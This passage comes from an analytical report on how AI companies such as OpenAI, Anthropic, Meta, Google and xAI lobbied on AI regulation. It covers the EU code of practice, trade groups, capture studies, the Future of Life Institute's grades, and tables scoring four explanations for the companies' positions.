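Signing the code did not mean a company supported the act. In 2023, OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the act, arguing that models like GPT-4 should escape strict duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google DeepMind had also resisted having such models classed as high-risk. Both companies had to comply with the act whether or not they signed the code, but the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

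In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether to pass a law now and which government should write it. European legislators had already settled both questions, and there the two companies made the same choice. The code's safety chapter covers much of the same ground as SB 53, and in most cases it also calls for outside evaluation of the most advanced models. OpenAI therefore accepted in Europe, at least in principle, something it opposed in Massachusetts a year later. In Europe one regulator covers the whole market and receives the reports privately, whereas the Massachusetts evaluators would answer to one state and publish their findings. This suggests that OpenAI minds publicity and having several regulators more than it minds evaluation itself.

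The joint signature is much weaker evidence about the companies' rivalry. Neither could have hurt the other by refusing, and refusal would have brought more scrutiny, so even bitter rivals would probably have signed. Signing was also useful for OpenAI's American lobbying. Within two weeks of the Commission's first list of signatories, Chris Lehane was citing the code as a reason for California to exempt OpenAI from state requirements.

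Meta's refusal to sign is more revealing, because the company gave up these advantages and still had to obey the act. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta's release of open models cannot fully explain its refusal, because the French developer Mistral also releases them and signed. The refusal fits equally well with a sincere belief that this sort of regulation does harm and with an expectation of help from Washington, since the Trump administration was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

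xAI's partial signature looks at first like a clear statement of priorities. The company said that it "supports AI safety", in a statement carried by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and it rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency. That matches what Musk has said about AI risk for years. But a year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a failing grade overall and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Mistral, which had signed all three chapters, came last of the nine companies. A signature on the code is evidently a poor guide to how carefully a company works.

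### Trade groups and private lobbying

Anthropic belongs to TechNet, a trade group that has repeatedly lobbied against Anthropic's positions. TechNet suggested a moratorium on state frontier laws in March 2025, opposed SB 53 that summer, and objected to the audits in SB 315 in May 2026. Anthropic publicly took the other side each time and was still a member in May 2026. OpenAI, another member, had also endorsed SB 315.

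Companies join trade groups for many reasons, and a single member rarely controls what the group says. But members can leave, as Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber was fighting climate rules. By staying in TechNet, Anthropic helped pay for lobbying that it said was wrong, though its gifts to Public First Action were probably far larger than its dues. Its membership is weak evidence that it did not act from conviction, and the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had kept quiet about the bills itself.

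Google and Meta kept quiet about SB 315, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, opposed it. The Future of Life Institute lists the association's position under each company's name, which is fair as long as neither company disowns it. A month later, Google published its own plan for yearly audits under a federal regulator. Google may have objected only to a state imposing the audits. If so, it could have said this in Illinois in its own name and would then have had to defend the position publicly.

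Some of the few documented cases support the suspicion, often held by people who follow AI policy, that companies resist regulation more in private than in public. OpenAI was trying to weaken the European act in 2023, the same year Altman publicly invited Congress to regulate his industry. Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 was much weaker than its chief executive's essays.

Anthropic's earlier private conduct matched its public position. During the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, Semafor journalist Albergotti reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was lobbying Congress against it. Quiet lobbying wins little public credit, so this is better evidence of conviction than Amodei's newspaper article.

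A later report is harder to interpret. In October 2026 Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl story that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic may have been holding out for a stronger law, or it may have been resisting federal control. A month earlier, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators had wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. If those terms survived until October, Anthropic could have objected to the override, as safety groups did, or to the blocking power, because it had just lost a product to a federal order.

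Companies exert much of this influence without taking a position on a bill. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported in June that a dozen congressional aides had taken an industry-funded trip to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to preempt state laws. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. The trip shows how much access a company can have without signing a letter, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a clause as a result.

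### Studies and scorecards of the companies' lobbying

In January and February 2024, before SB 1047 had its first hearing, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts came from government, universities and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss, as a channel of influence. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

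Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Few shared the popular fear that established firms would use heavy regulation to keep out newcomers. Most also thought American AI policy had not yet been captured. There was hardly any frontier regulation to capture in early 2024, so this was as much a prediction as a finding, but it has held up fairly well. The companies and their trade groups have spent much more effort on weakening bills than on burdening small competitors.

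Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome that is against the public interest and caused by industry influence. The late cuts to SB 53 were plausibly against the public interest, since they removed the law's main means of verification, but nobody outside the negotiations can establish that industry influence caused them. The experts gave several motives for industry lobbying, including profit, a lighter regulatory burden, predictable rules and the wish "to look good". One warned against treating the industry as a single actor with a single motive.

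*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes a much harsher view. It identifies 249 instances of what it considers mechanisms of capture, and finds that the most common justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* mentions lobbying, political donations and the movement of former policymakers into jobs at AI companies. OpenAI and Meta both argued that SB 1047 would harm innovation, so the finding fits the American debate. But people also use that argument when it is true, and a count of how often companies use a tactic does not show that it changed a law or that the law would otherwise have been better.

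The Future of Life Institute comes closest to grading the companies' lobbying. It had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The experts gave each company a single grade for information sharing and public messaging, so policy engagement, one of ten indicators in that category, has no separate grade.

| Company | Information sharing and public messaging | Overall |
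|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The order of the grades broadly matches the record of endorsements, but the grades are a rough measure. Companies get credit in the same category for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its 2025 statement against superintelligence. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and clashed with OpenAI over a subpoena. The evidence also predates OpenAI's letters to Massachusetts and Anthropic's leaked draft, and the draft would probably have lowered Anthropic's grade.

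The index's underlying record lists "No public stance" on SB 53 for OpenAI, Meta and xAI, although OpenAI had written to the governor asking for an exemption. The index cites that letter elsewhere, as evidence about preemption. A reader who compared only the SB 53 entries would conclude that OpenAI and xAI had behaved the same way.

The institute concludes that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated commitments, but doesn't give Meta this advice, presumably because Meta has promised less. The conclusion is reasonable for OpenAI's record up to the spring of 2026, but weaker for xAI because the index finds almost no xAI policy positions to compare with Musk's warnings.

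### Scoring the four explanations

The table shows how well each of the four explanations for the companies' positions fits the evidence in each case. "Good" means the explanation accounts for most of the positions companies took, "partial" means it accounts for one or two, and "poor" means it conflicts with most of the evidence.

| Case | Competitive advantage | Business model | Conviction | Reputation |
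|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial |
| SB 53 | Poor | Partial | Good | Good |
| Federal moratorium | Partial | Good | Good | Partial |
| RAISE Act and election spending | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial |
| Illinois | Partial | Good | Partial | Good |
| Massachusetts | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial |
| Slowdown and federal bills | Partial | Good | Partial | Good |
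| European code | Poor | Good | Partial | Partial |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because the entries are judgments and the cases aren't independent. Legislators copied one another's bills, and the same few lobbyists worked on most of them.

Competitive advantage explains at most part of any company's position. It helps explain Musk's support for SB 1047, which exposed OpenAI to more liability than xAI, and Anthropic's support for the child safety clause in Illinois. In most other cases, the companies passed up easy chances to hurt each other. The exemption OpenAI proposed from California's rules would also have covered Anthropic, and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 even though the bill no longer contained the clause that threatened OpenAI.

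Conviction and concern for reputation explain Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 equally well. Anthropic did not fight to restore the audits, which a company acting from conviction might have done, but it also did not avoid a quarrel with the president's advisers, as one managing its reputation might have.

Conviction and business model also explain Anthropic's position on the moratorium about equally well. Anthropic had less to fear from the state laws at stake than its competitors did, but it could have said nothing, and the private lobbying that Albergotti reported makes reputation alone an unlikely reason. Business interests better explain the lobbying by Google and Meta, which followed those interests closely.

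In Illinois, OpenAI supported the liability shield because it was exposed to lawsuits, and later retreated because of public embarrassment. The business and reputation explanations are harder to separate for Anthropic's draft federal bill. The bill's weakness would have protected Anthropic's own products, which fits the business explanation, while the gap between the draft and Amodei's essays fits a concern for reputation. Both explanations are probably true, since a company that values its public reputation has a reason to protect its business in private.

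Some splits also concern real questions of policy. One sign of this is that people with no AI product to sell divide along the same lines, as they do on preemption and SB 1047. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to override his own state's AI law, while Bullock thought even a strong federal framework was not worth three years without new state laws. Geoffrey Hinton supported SB 1047, but Mozilla had serious doubts about its treatment of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic could have disagreed about either question even if they were not competitors.

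The liability shield in SB 3444 fails this test. It is hard to find anyone without a financial stake, other than the bill's sponsor, who defended the shield, so commercial interest probably explains OpenAI's support.

The Massachusetts case passes this test, though less clearly. OpenAI and Anthropic each preferred the rule closest to its existing practice, but they also disagreed about whether one state should set rules for models used everywhere, and whether outsiders should report to the public or only to the company and its regulator. Legislators would have had to answer both questions even if the two had been one company.
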